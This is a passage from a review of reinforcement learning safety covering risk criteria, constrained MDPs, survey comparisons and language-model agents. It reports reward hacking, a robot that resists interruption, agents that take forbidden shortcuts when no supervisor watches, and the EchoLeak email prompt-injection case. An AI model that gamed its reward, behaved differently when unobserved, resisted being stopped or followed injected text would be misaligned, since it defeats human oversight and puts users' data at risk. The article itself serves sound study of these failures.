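# Reinforcement learning safety: what the surveys cover, and the open problems of predictability, robustness and controllability

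## What reinforcement learning optimises, and what safe, robust, predictable and controllable mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The system tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought high numbers, without being shown the right answer. Engineers use the method to control helicopters and robots, and to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

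Safety researchers study how reinforcement learning systems cause harm and how to prevent it. A system can cause harm while it is still learning, because it learns by trial and error and some of the actions it tries are harmful. It can also cause harm after release, when it meets a situation that its training never contained, pursues a reward that its designers specified badly, or carries on after someone has tried to stop it. Researchers use the field's terms inconsistently, and "safe" alone has at least four meanings in the literature.

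### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a household robot carries dishes from the table to the kitchen sink. At each time step $t$, its sensors register the state $s_t$, which includes where the robot is, what it holds and what blocks its way. The robot takes an action $a_t$, such as rolling forward or closing its gripper. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the robot receives a reward $r_{t+1}$, a single number such as +1 when a dish reaches the sink or −5 when one breaks. The rule that turns states into actions is called the *policy*. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights.

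In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that experts supply. Reinforcement learning suits tasks where people know what they want but can't spell out how to get it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give chess as an example. The designers of the dish robot likewise specify a reward and leave the method open. This saves them a great deal of work, but they don't know beforehand what method the training will produce.

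The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Its ingredients are:

- $S$, the set of possible states, and $A$, the set of possible actions;
- $P$, the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for each current state and action;
- $r$, the reward function;
- $\mu$, the probabilities of the various starting states;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

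"Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the earlier history makes no further difference.

A policy at work in an MDP produces a trajectory $\tau$, the whole sequence of states and actions in one run. The *return* of that run, $G(\tau)$, is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return:

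$$G(\tau)=r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots, \qquad \max_\pi J(\pi) \;\text{ with }\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G(\tau)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the trajectories that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. (Usage varies a little. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the word "return" to the average itself.)

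The discount factor $\gamma$ matters for safety because it sets how much later consequences count in training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for less than 0.003%. If a robot trained with the lower value stacks plates so badly that they topple a hundred steps later, the penalty barely counts against the way it stacked them.

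In most applications the learner does not know $P$ in advance and has to learn what actions do by trying them. In ε-greedy exploration, a common method, the learner takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best. García and Fernández point out that most such methods are "blind to the risk of actions". The random move is as likely to be a swerve towards the stairs as a harmless turn on the spot.

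### Training, deployment and simulators

Training is the period in which an algorithm changes the policy, and deployment is the period in which people use the result. Engineers often stop the learning at the end of training and deploy the policy unchanged, but some systems keep training during operation. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), a glossary of AI terms from the international standards bodies, calls this "continuous learning". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, notes that continued learning undermines the safety checks because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined.

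How much failures during learning matter depends on where the training takes place. A simulated robot can fall down the stairs ten thousand times and use up only computing time. When a real robot falls, it damages hardware and may injure someone. A helicopter-control contest at a 2009 reinforcement learning competition judged entries on their performance after the learning phase. According to García and Fernández, the winning team started from several neural networks that imitated error-free teachers and improved them by simulated evolution. Crashes carried large negative rewards, so a high final score implied few crashes at the end, but the scoring did not count crashes during learning. García and Fernández argue that reducing crashes during learning would be particularly valuable for real robots, which learn while they operate.

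No simulator matches the world exactly. A policy trained in one may rely on something that holds only there, such as a floor with the same grip everywhere. Researchers call a difference between the conditions of training and those of use a *distribution shift*. Data from the real world can also be inadequate. The Bureau of Indian Standards document warns that repeated learning from observations can overemphasise common cases and miss extreme but critical ones.

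### Language models

A language model fits the same loop, though less obviously than a robot. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy is the model itself. The reward often arrives only once, when the answer is complete, and comes mainly from two kinds of source.

One is human preference. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) divides the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, into three phases. Engineers first train the model to imitate good answers. People then compare answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Finally a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. As *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) explains, this last phase also includes a penalty for drifting away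 from a reference version of the model, which keeps the training stable. In symbols, the algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(q,o)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r_\phi(q,o)$ is the reward model's score for answer $o$ to question $q$, KL is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The weak point is $r_\phi$. It is a learned guess at what people like, and the quality of the final model depends directly on it.

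The other source is a program that checks the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics among the typical checks, and no reward model is necessary. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives the objective as

$$J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\;o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|q)}\left[r(o,a)\right]$$

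This is the average reward of the model's output $o$ against a reference answer $a$, over the questions in a data set $D$. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) found that human feedback was still the dominant method for aligning models with what people want, while checkable rewards significantly improved step-by-step reasoning. Developers also train models over many turns, where the model calls a tool, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, reads the result and acts again. Such a language-model agent is closer to the dish robot than a chatbot is, because its actions change something outside the conversation.

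### Why a good average is not safety

Reinforcement learning optimises an average in both robots and language models. In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) warned that an average can be a "treacherous" basis for decisions and complained that most researchers in the field had ignored the problem. García and Fernández reproduce his example of an MDP with three states and two policies, $\pi$ and $\mu$ (here $\mu$ is a policy, not the starting probabilities).

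| Policy | Average return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ | $311+2\gamma$ | $44+2\gamma$ |
| $\mu$ | $310+2\gamma$ | $310+2\gamma$ |

The term $2\gamma$ is the same in all four cells, so the discount factor does not affect the comparison. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects $\pi$ because its average return is higher by 1. Every run of $\mu$ yields the same return, since its worst case equals its average. The worst run of $\pi$ yields 266 less than that.

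The average return also doesn't show how often a policy goes wrong. Suppose a policy has only two outcomes, and the bad one has a return of 44. If the bad outcome occurs in one run out of ten, the other needs a return of about 341 to bring the average to 311. If it occurs in one run out of a thousand, the other needs only about 311.3. Both policies have the same $J$, but the first goes wrong a hundred times as often, which would matter a good deal to a hospital choosing between them.

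Whether $\pi$ is a bad choice depends on what the numbers represent. If they are a trader's profits over many thousands of small deals, the extra 1 adds up and $\pi$ is sensible. But $\pi$ is a bad choice if 44 represents a robot knocking someone down the stairs. The designer can partly fix this by giving such a serious harm a far larger penalty, but has to anticipate the harm and decide how large the penalty should be. Even then, a large penalty barely changes the average if the harm is rare enough. A penalty of 10,000 on an event with a probability of one in a million lowers the average by 0.01, much less than the margin of 1 in Heger's example. One answer is to use constrained MDPs, which put a separate limit on harm.

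Heger's own answer was to rank policies by their worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w\in\Omega_\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,w}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $\Omega_\pi$ is the set of trajectories that can occur under $\pi$. His learning algorithm keeps an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ of what each action is worth in each state, and after each step replaces it with

$$\min\left(\hat Q(s_t,a_t),\;\; r_{t+1}+\gamma\max_{a}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a)\right)$$

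The estimate can fall but never rise, so a single unlucky outcome permanently lowers an action's estimated value. García and Fernández recount that Gaskett tried the algorithm in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff and found it extremely pessimistic. His learner ended up jumping off the cliff from the starting square, because it predicted a fall at the end of every route and rated an immediate fall as better than a fall after several steps. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive", which seems right for most tasks without an opponent, since almost any useful action could conceivably have a terrible outcome.

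### Four meanings of "safe"

Since neither the average nor the worst case is adequate as a definition of safety, a looser definition is needed. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning, deployment or both. This is broad enough to include a method that causes damage throughout training but none after deployment, as well as one that causes none in training but offers no guarantee about deployment.

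Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call the term "heavily overloaded" and separate four senses:

- *Consistent performance.* The system does well under varied conditions. The dish robot works by day and by lamplight.
- *Constraints kept.* The system stays within limits that people have set, such as a top speed near children.
- *Correct objective.* The reward matches what people want. If the robot earns +1 for each dish in the sink, and nobody thought to exclude clean ones, a policy that empties the cupboard into the sink scores very well.
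- *Acceptance of human intervention.* People can interrupt the system, for instance with an emergency stop.

Definitions of safety as keeping constraints differ in strictness, so calling a system "safe" doesn't show how reliably it keeps them. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a definition by Hans and colleagues in which people label states as safe or unsafe, and a system is safe only if it never reaches an unsafe one. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) reports a less strict scale from research on robot control, on which a method may guarantee that a constraint holds, make it hold with a certain probability, or only encourage it.

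The demands for a correct objective and for human intervention both go back to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He wrote that people who use "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez read this as an invitation to two lines of work, getting the purpose right and being able to interfere. Their definition adds both requirements to the one by García and Fernández. They don't think an emergency stop makes a system safe by itself, but they consider it mandatory for every real-world application. They also say that no algorithm is good enough to make a system safe if its objective is wrong.

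### Robustness, predictability and controllability

"Safe" is therefore too broad for most purposes, so it helps to ask about narrower properties. ISO/IEC lists robustness, predictability and controllability as separate aspects of trustworthiness.

*Robustness* is how well performance and safety hold up under changed conditions, faults or attack. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez credit Morimoto and Doya with introducing the term "robust reinforcement learning" for methods that allow for disturbed inputs and errors in the model of the task. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez extend the term to cover uncertainty in any information the system receives. A claim of robustness means little without a stated range of changes, since a robot may cope with wet tiles but fail in dim light. In a robust MDP, that range is a set of possible transition probabilities.

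*Predictability* is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do, and when and how often it will fail. It depends partly on who is predicting, so an engineer with a year of logs can predict the dish robot better than a guest can. Someone can also know how often a system fails without knowing when, or the reverse. They may know that the robot drops one plate in 500 but not which plate, or that it drops wet plates but not how many will be wet.

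*Controllability* is how reliably people can stop, correct or limit a system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) requires a controllable system to show the controller enough of its state to act on, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system is "out of control" if it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute instructions, whether because of a broken connection, a defect, a lack of resources or a security problem. The controller may be a person or another external agent. The European Defence Agency defines controllability in the same way. In control theory, the word instead means that some sequence of inputs could steer a system from any state to any other, so a system can be controllable in that sense even if people have no way to switch it off.

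Safety, robustness, predictability and controllability are each distinct from performing the task correctly. ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit system that wrongly blocks a loan because it overestimates the risk of default. The system has failed, but it has not entered an unsafe state. A system can also operate exactly as specified while in an unsafe state.

The dish robot can lose robustness, predictability or controllability while it keeps the other two. Suppose it trained on wood and tile, and a customer has deep carpet. Its wheels drag, it tips, and the plates break. The maker had tested the robot on carpet and printed a warning in the manual, and the stop button works. People predicted the failure and could halt it, so the robot lacks only robustness.

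Now suppose a different version carries dishes equally well on every floor and in any light, and stops when someone presses the button. On about one trip in 500, though, it swings its arm out sideways. Its average accident record is well within the limit the maker set. Engineers know how often the arm swings but have found no pattern in when it happens, so nobody can say when to stand back. This robot is robust and controllable, but unpredictable to anyone standing next to it.

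A last version never drops anything on any floor, and its makers can predict its path to the centimetre. They can also predict that if someone presses stop halfway to the kitchen, it will finish the trip first. Its reward counts dishes in the sink and broken dishes. The formula for $J$ has no term for the stop button, and training on more kinds of floor would not add one.

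## What the surveys cover and which problems they list

Surveys of reinforcement learning safety differ in whether they cover problems such as a robot ignoring its stop button. Control engineers generally take the reward and the safety limits as given, and look for a policy that earns the reward within those limits. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, doubt that the reward describes what people want. Recent surveys of language-model agents draw on both fields and add problems from computer security.

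### Surveys that trust the objective

In 2015 the field had no established way to sort its methods, so García and Fernández sorted them by what each one changes. Some methods change the goal, so that the learner maximises its worst-case return, its average return minus a penalty for risk, or its average return subject to limits. Other methods keep the ordinary goal and change which actions the learner tries. Most of these rely on outside knowledge. Engineers give the learner a head start from examples, derive a policy from demonstrations, or let a teacher advise it while it learns. A few use an estimate of risk to steer exploration. The two groups overlap, since a learner with a different goal also explores differently.

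The two kinds of methods also differ in when they protect the learner. Most methods that change the goal aim for a policy that is safe at the end of training, and the learner typically has to visit dangerous states repeatedly before it can estimate the risk well. A teacher can protect the learner from the first step, but in most teacher methods the alarm depends only on the current state, so it may come too late, for example when a robot already has one wheel over the top stair. García and Fernández left combining early protection with long-range foresight as an open problem. They also wanted danger detection to be automatic, because a human teacher may step in once but not in a nearly identical situation later, or may change their mind about what is risky while the robot is still learning.

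Another of their open problems is how to measure risk in a way that carries over from one task to the next. They borrow an example from Geibel and Wysotzki. A learner moves around a grid with two goal squares, one of them next to a square that counts as an error. Each move goes astray with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal earns 1, everything else earns 0, and entering an error square ends the run. The worst outcome is the same under every policy, so a worst-case criterion can't rank them. Variance, the usual measure of how widely returns spread, does no better. If a policy reaches a goal with probability $p$, and we ignore discounting, the variance of its return is

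$$p(1-p)$$

A policy that succeeds 95% of the time has the same variance, 0.0475, as one that fails 95% of the time. Minimising variance could therefore produce a robot that reliably goes to the error square.

García and Fernández suggest unfamiliarity as a more portable measure. A learner can count how often it has updated its estimates in a state, or measure how far the state is from those it has seen, and neither calculation depends on the task. The idea is useful, but unfamiliarity is only loosely linked to harm. The top of the stairs is dangerous for the dish robot even if it has been there many times, and most new rooms are harmless.

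At the time, García and Fernández thought that limits on the learner were intuitively the natural solution, but that many of the resulting problems were computationally intractable. This has changed a good deal. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the constrained MDP the prevalent formalism of recent years and build their survey around it. (They credit Wachi and colleagues with a 2024 comparison of the various ways to write a constraint.) They close with five open problems:

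- *Zero violations during training.* Most algorithms keep their limits only on average, or only after enough learning.
- *An incomplete view.* A robot with few sensors, or a car at a blind corner, has to stay safe without knowing the full state.
- *Safety without a central controller.* Each of several agents sees only its own surroundings, but together they have to respect a shared limit.
- *Competing agents.* Agents with different owners and different goals each have limits of their own.
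- *Change over time.* New agents join, old ones leave and the rules change, and the system has to stay safe throughout.

Harm during learning was already an open problem in 2015, and it is still listed as one eleven years later. Kushwaha and colleagues want a method that, without human supervision, either avoids all safety violations or provably bounds them. They think the learner could do this by exploring very cautiously, or by starting with knowledge of how its environment works or with a policy that is already safe. But a learner that is too cautious never tries better actions and gets stuck with a mediocre policy. Some methods have avoided every violation on particular tasks by using a model to predict violations, but nobody has a general solution for complicated continuous tasks.

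Because the robot sees only part of its surroundings, a designer has to choose between two imperfect safety requirements. The first is that an action be safe in every state that fits what the robot has seen. Under this rule, a dish robot would never open a closed door, because a child might be standing behind it. The second is that an action be safe with high probability, which requires someone to choose the probability and give a believable estimate of how often children stand behind doors.

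Other surveys in this tradition are organised around practical questions. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* has five, which it abbreviates to "2H3W": how to find a safe policy, how much data this takes, what applications exist, what benchmarks allow a fair comparison, and what challenges remain. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) starts from the needs of real products and lists nine obstacles, only one of which is safety constraints. The others include small amounts of data, delays in sensors and rewards, operators who want to understand what a policy does, and reward functions that nobody has fully specified. Control engineers usually leave out this last problem.

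### Surveys that doubt the objective

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, start from accidents, by which they mean unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They leave privacy, security and fairness to others. An office cleaning robot illustrates their five problems:

- *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster.
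- *Reward hacking.* Its designers reward it for an office without visible mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people can't answer a question about every object.
- *Safe exploration.* While trying out mopping strategies, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift.* It takes habits that worked in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

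Amodei and colleagues group these problems by what went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designers wrote down the wrong objective, so even perfect learning from unlimited data would lead to harm. In scalable oversight, the designers can recognise the right behaviour, but checking it often is impractical. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, but the data is poor or the model is too simple for the task. Amodei and colleagues found a sizable literature on exploration and shift, and much less on wrong objectives.

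"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests looking for a general measure of side effects because designers can't list everything a robot shouldn't disturb. García and Fernández wanted a general measure of risk for much the same reason. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, so a penalty for disturbance that engineers train on one job might transfer to another. The penalty is hard to define, though. If it counts every difference from the starting state, the robot will resist changes that people make. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

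*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned problems of this kind into small test worlds, none larger than ten squares by ten. Each world has a reward $R$, which the learner sees and trains on, and a performance score $R^*$, which is hidden from the learner and measures what the researchers actually want.

- If $R=R^*$, the world poses a *robustness* problem: the reward is right, but something makes it hard to earn. The four worlds of this kind test self-modification, distributional shift, adversaries and safe exploration.
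- If $R\neq R^*$, it poses a *specification* problem: the reward leaves out something that people care about. The five worlds of this kind test interruption, side effects, behaviour when a supervisor is absent, and reward gaming, which has two worlds.

Leike and colleagues left out oversight, interpretability and problems with several agents. They considered these important but found them harder to build as grids.

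The researchers trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In most specification worlds, both got a high reward but a poor hidden score. For example, both took a forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was away. This is unsurprising, since neither algorithm had a way to guess at $R^*$. Both also did poorly on robustness. In one world they had to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, which the researchers moved up or down by one square for the test. Reaching the goal earns 50, but Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5, and some runs went straight into the lava. In the exploration world, both learned to reach the goal without touching the water, but only after stepping into it more than a hundred times.

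Leike and colleagues suggest that specification problems deserve priority. A more robust learner collects more reward, so training encourages robustness, whereas a faulty reward gives the learner no incentive to correct it. This difference is real but limited, because training rewards robustness only against conditions that occur during training. The lava learners, for example, had never encountered the moved bridge during training. Rare harms also barely change the average return, so the learner has little incentive to avoid them. The learners in the water environment did eventually learn to stay out of the water, but a real robot would not have survived entering it the first time.

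*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) extended the list to machine learning as a whole. Its four headings are robustness, monitoring, alignment, and systemic safety, which concerns the wider setting in which people deploy a system. Monitoring is the most relevant of these to predictability, since it includes noticing when a system has met something unusual or has started to behave unexpectedly.

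### What the two traditions leave to each other

Kushwaha and colleagues reasonably call work on reward specification "complementary" to safe reinforcement learning. A constrained method needs someone to write a cost function that assigns a number to each action in each state, and the method doesn't limit harms that the function omits. If the dish robot's cost function counts only collisions with people, the robot can stay within its limit and still smash a vase on every trip. Conversely, a robot with a correct objective can still hurt someone while it learns.

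Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez come closest to combining the two traditions. Their definition of safety includes a correct objective and human intervention, and they add a checklist for practitioners that covers algorithm design, the training environment and ethics.

Surveys of language-model agents have to cover more topics. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has two parts, one on safety and robustness and the other on privacy and system security. It places each risk at one of five stages in an agent's work: perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. The open challenges it lists are agents that keep changing themselves, monitoring and verification during operation, personalisation that protects private data, and the trade-off between trust and usefulness.

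The table compares five of the lists. "Listed" means the survey names the problem among its main problems or open issues, and "set aside" means it explicitly leaves the problem to other work. A dash means the problem is not on the list, though the survey may mention it in passing.

| Problem | García and Fernández | Amodei and colleagues | Leike and colleagues | Kushwaha and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
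|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm during learning | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | – |
| Conditions that change | – | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| A flawed objective | – | Listed | Listed | Set aside | – |
| Oversight too costly to apply often | – | Listed | Set aside | – | – |
| Automatic detection of danger | Listed | – | – | – | Listed |
| A risk measure that carries over between tasks | Listed | – | – | – | – |
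| Resistance to interruption | – | – | Listed | – | – |
| An incomplete view of the state | – | – | – | Listed | – |
| Several agents at once | – | – | Set aside | Listed | Formal theory set aside |
| Deliberate attack | – | Set aside | Listed | – | Listed |
| Privacy | – | Set aside | – | – | Listed |

The two control-engineering surveys, by García and Fernández and by Kushwaha and colleagues, list neither flawed objectives nor resistance to interruption as problems. The robot that finishes its trip before stopping would look safe by their standards, as long as it kept within its cost limits. Amodei and Leike say little about what happens when the house has two robots.

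### Several agents at once

The usual model for safety with several agents is the constrained Markov game. Each of $N$ agents chooses an action, the world responds to all the actions together, and every agent $i$ has a reward and one or more costs of its own:

$$P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N),\qquad r_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N),\qquad c_i^{(j)}(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$$

Here $c_i^{(j)}$ is agent $i$'s $j$-th cost. Two policies that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, two dish robots in the same corridor could each keep to their speed limit and never hit a wall, but still collide at a corner. The cost of the collision depends on what both robots did, so the designer can't split it into separate parts and have each robot limit only its own.

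If both robots have the same owner, engineers can treat them as a single learner with a joint action. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has five possible moves, two robots have 25 joint actions and ten have almost ten million. Kushwaha and colleagues describe MACPO, an algorithm by Gu and colleagues that updates the robots one after another. Each update keeps the new policy close to the old one, so that a change in one robot can't push another over its limits. In theory, if the team starts within its limits, no round of updates lowers the team's reward or breaks a limit. A centralised method like this still needs a controller that has access to every robot's state during training, which a large fleet may not have.

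Zhang and colleagues proposed a decentralised method in which each agent coordinates only with neighbours a few links away in a communication network. They proved that the whole system still improves and respects its constraints if the agents update in sequence. Kushwaha and colleagues count this among very few works on decentralised safety. Communication remains the weak point, because an agent may not receive another's position in time to react.

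Assigning blame is also difficult. After a collision, the learning algorithm has to determine which agent's policy to change. One proposal penalizes each agent for the risk its own action added. But in a head-on collision, either robot could have prevented the accident by staying put, so each receives the full blame, and both may learn never to enter the corridor.

Things get worse when the agents belong to rival owners and have no common reward. Game theorists would look for a constrained Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can raise its own reward without breaking its own limits, given what the others do:

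$$\pi_i\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;J_i(\pi,\pi_{-i})\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i^{(j)}}(\pi,\pi_{-i})\le d_i^{(j)}\;\text{for every } j$$

The symbol $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents other than $i$, and $d_i^{(j)}$ is the limit on agent $i$'s $j$-th cost. Kushwaha and colleagues report that algorithms for computing such equilibria are not well developed. Even with a good algorithm, one car's safety would depend on the other cars following their equilibrium policies. If the other drivers are reckless enough, a car may be able to guarantee its limit only by not driving at all.

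Learning agents also change one another's environment. A robot's policy can become unsafe without changing, because what the robot learned about its neighbour may be wrong after the neighbour's next update. The robot then has to detect the change and adapt before an accident happens, and researchers have studied this very little.

Leike and colleagues set multi-agent safety aside, but one of the worlds they built illustrates the problem on a small scale. The learner picks one of two boxes. A "foe" predicts the learner's next choice from its earlier ones and puts the reward in the box the learner is least likely to pick. The best response is to choose at random, which A2C learned to do almost perfectly. Rainbow, which tends towards a fixed action in each situation, repeatedly walked into a wall until its random exploration moves pushed it left or right. This worked reasonably well until the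 training schedule cut the random moves to 1% of all moves, so Rainbow's early results were a poor guide to its later performance.

### Is the safety of AI agents an old problem?

*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a May 2026 workshop paper, argues that many failures of today's AI agents are instances of problems that reinforcement learning formalised decades ago. These agents act on observations and feedback about their progress, and their actions have delayed consequences, as in the standard reinforcement learning problem. The paper argues that the field's safety literature offers tools to diagnose and address these failures, and that real agents could in turn expose gaps in the field's benchmarks and theory.

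The formal part of the claim is easy to accept, and Qi and colleagues also use an MDP. Because an agent rarely sees the whole state, they extend the MDP to a *partially observable* one, which adds a set of possible observations and a function $Z(o|s,a)$, the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$ after action $a$. For a coding agent, the state might be everything on the company's servers, the observation might be the files it has opened, and the action might be a tool call. Almost any series of decisions fits an MDP, from a game of chess to a tax return, so the fit alone doesn't show that a method that works on grids or robot arms will work on an agent.

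In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this more directly by converting the 2017 gridworlds into text and giving them to four language models without explaining the goals. The earlier failures recurred. In the absent supervisor gridworld, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 28.09 on the visible reward but 13.39 on the hidden score.

The models failed partly, but not entirely, because nobody had told them the goal. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in a boat race where the learner earns reward for crossing arrow tiles but is supposed to complete laps. Telling one Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, while a related model with longer reasoning reached 48.42 without any instruction.

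Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored badly on both rewards, with no such gap between them. After training, the largest model scored about 40 on the visible reward and about 25 on the hidden one in the absent-supervisor world. That run stopped early for lack of budget, but the gap is clear enough.

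Çağatan and Zhao think this old problem has a new cause in language models. A network trained from scratch explores clumsily and may find the safe route by chance. A language model can understand the environment from the start, so it goes for the nearest reward and doesn't explore further. This difference would be important, but two of their environments don't support it well. In the absent-supervisor environment, the shortcut gives more reward whenever the supervisor is away, so a learner that had tried every route would still take it. In the boat race, trained models that moved back and forth over one tile earned a visible reward of about 22, while the untrained model, which completed laps, earned about 24. These rewards are nearly the same, and better exploration wouldn't change that. Çağatan and Zhao also tried finer-grained feedback, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory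 and a bonus for randomness. None of them helped, as one would expect if the reward itself is at fault.

Their island world, a copy of the 2017 exploration test, is a fairer test of the explanation because its two scores are the same. The smaller models mistook water for the goal and kept walking into it. Ending quickly in the water incurred fewer step penalties than a long, fruitless walk, so training reinforced the mistake. This looks similar to an earlier failure, in which Gaskett's learner jumped off its cliff rather than delay the fall.

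Some results were better than in 2017. The large models almost solved the island world without training on it, presumably because they had already learned from text that water damages robots. When the small models trained on the lava world, their scores on the version with the moved bridge rose along with their training scores. These tests all used tiny grids, and Çağatan and Zhao name tool-using and coding agents as the next step.

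Many older methods need information that the designers of a language-model agent don't have. Someone can mark the deadly squares in a grid of a hundred, but nobody can list all the states of an agent with a browser and an email account, let alone sort them into safe and unsafe. Counting visits to a state is one way to measure how unfamiliar it is, but this doesn't help much when an agent hardly ever reads the same text twice. Constrained methods need a written cost function, which is hard to write for leaks of confidential data because the same paragraph can be harmless in one email and a serious leak in another.

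Prompt injection fits the old framework even less well. An MDP treats an observation as evidence about the state, but a language model's observations are text, which can contain instructions. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft patched. An attacker could expose sensitive data by sending a specially written email, without the user clicking on anything. One can describe this as an MDP with a hostile environment, but robust methods usually assume that disturbances stay within a stated range, and it isn't clear what range would contain every email an attacker might write.

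Qi and colleagues point out that the MDP framework applies mainly to agents trained or fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, while some agents rely on prompts alone. Developers of prompt-only agents have no training reward to correct or training objective to constrain.

Outside intervention seems to carry over best. García and Fernández describe teachers who step in when a learner is about to do something dangerous. Qi and colleagues recommend permission gates on tools, shields that check actions before they run, and ways for a person to approve an action or take over. A permission gate only checks whether an agent may make a particular call at that moment, so it doesn't require a map of every state. Human approval requires someone to be available, though, and Qi and colleagues observe that people increasingly supervise agents only from time to time.

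## Writing safety limits into the objective

A designer can discourage harm by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but has to guess how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the dish robot will bruise a few shins to make its trips faster, and if it is too large, the robot may never leave the kitchen. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer instead specifies how much harm is acceptable, and the learning algorithm calculates the penalty.

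### The constrained problem

A CMDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions $c_i(s,a)$, each with a limit $d_i$. A cost function could be 1 whenever the robot touches a person and 0 otherwise. Costs add up over a run in the same way as rewards, so every policy has an average cost as well as an average return. The task is to find the policy with the highest average return among those that keep every average cost within its limit:

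$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c_i(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,c_i(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 c_i(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\right]\le d_i\;\text{ for every } i$$

The average cost on the left of the limit is written $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ for short, or $J_c(\pi)$ if there is only one cost.

Suppose the robot can drive in two ways. Fast driving earns 10 per trip at an average cost of 5, slow driving earns 6 at an average cost of 1, and the limit is 3. Fast driving breaks the limit, and slow driving leaves part of it unused. The best solution is to toss a coin before each trip, which earns 8 on average at an average cost of 3. The robot meets the limit even though half of its trips have an average cost of 5, because the limit applies to the average over all trips. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman with the general result that the best policy in a finite CMDP needs no memory but may have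 to choose at random.

If a CMDP is small and its transition probabilities are known, engineers can solve it exactly. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The average return and average costs are weighted sums of these frequencies, so linear programming can find the frequencies that maximize return within the cost limits. A robot with a camera has far too many states for this method, so researchers turned to methods that learn by trial and error.

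### Learning the price of a violation

The most common method combines the return and the excess cost into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

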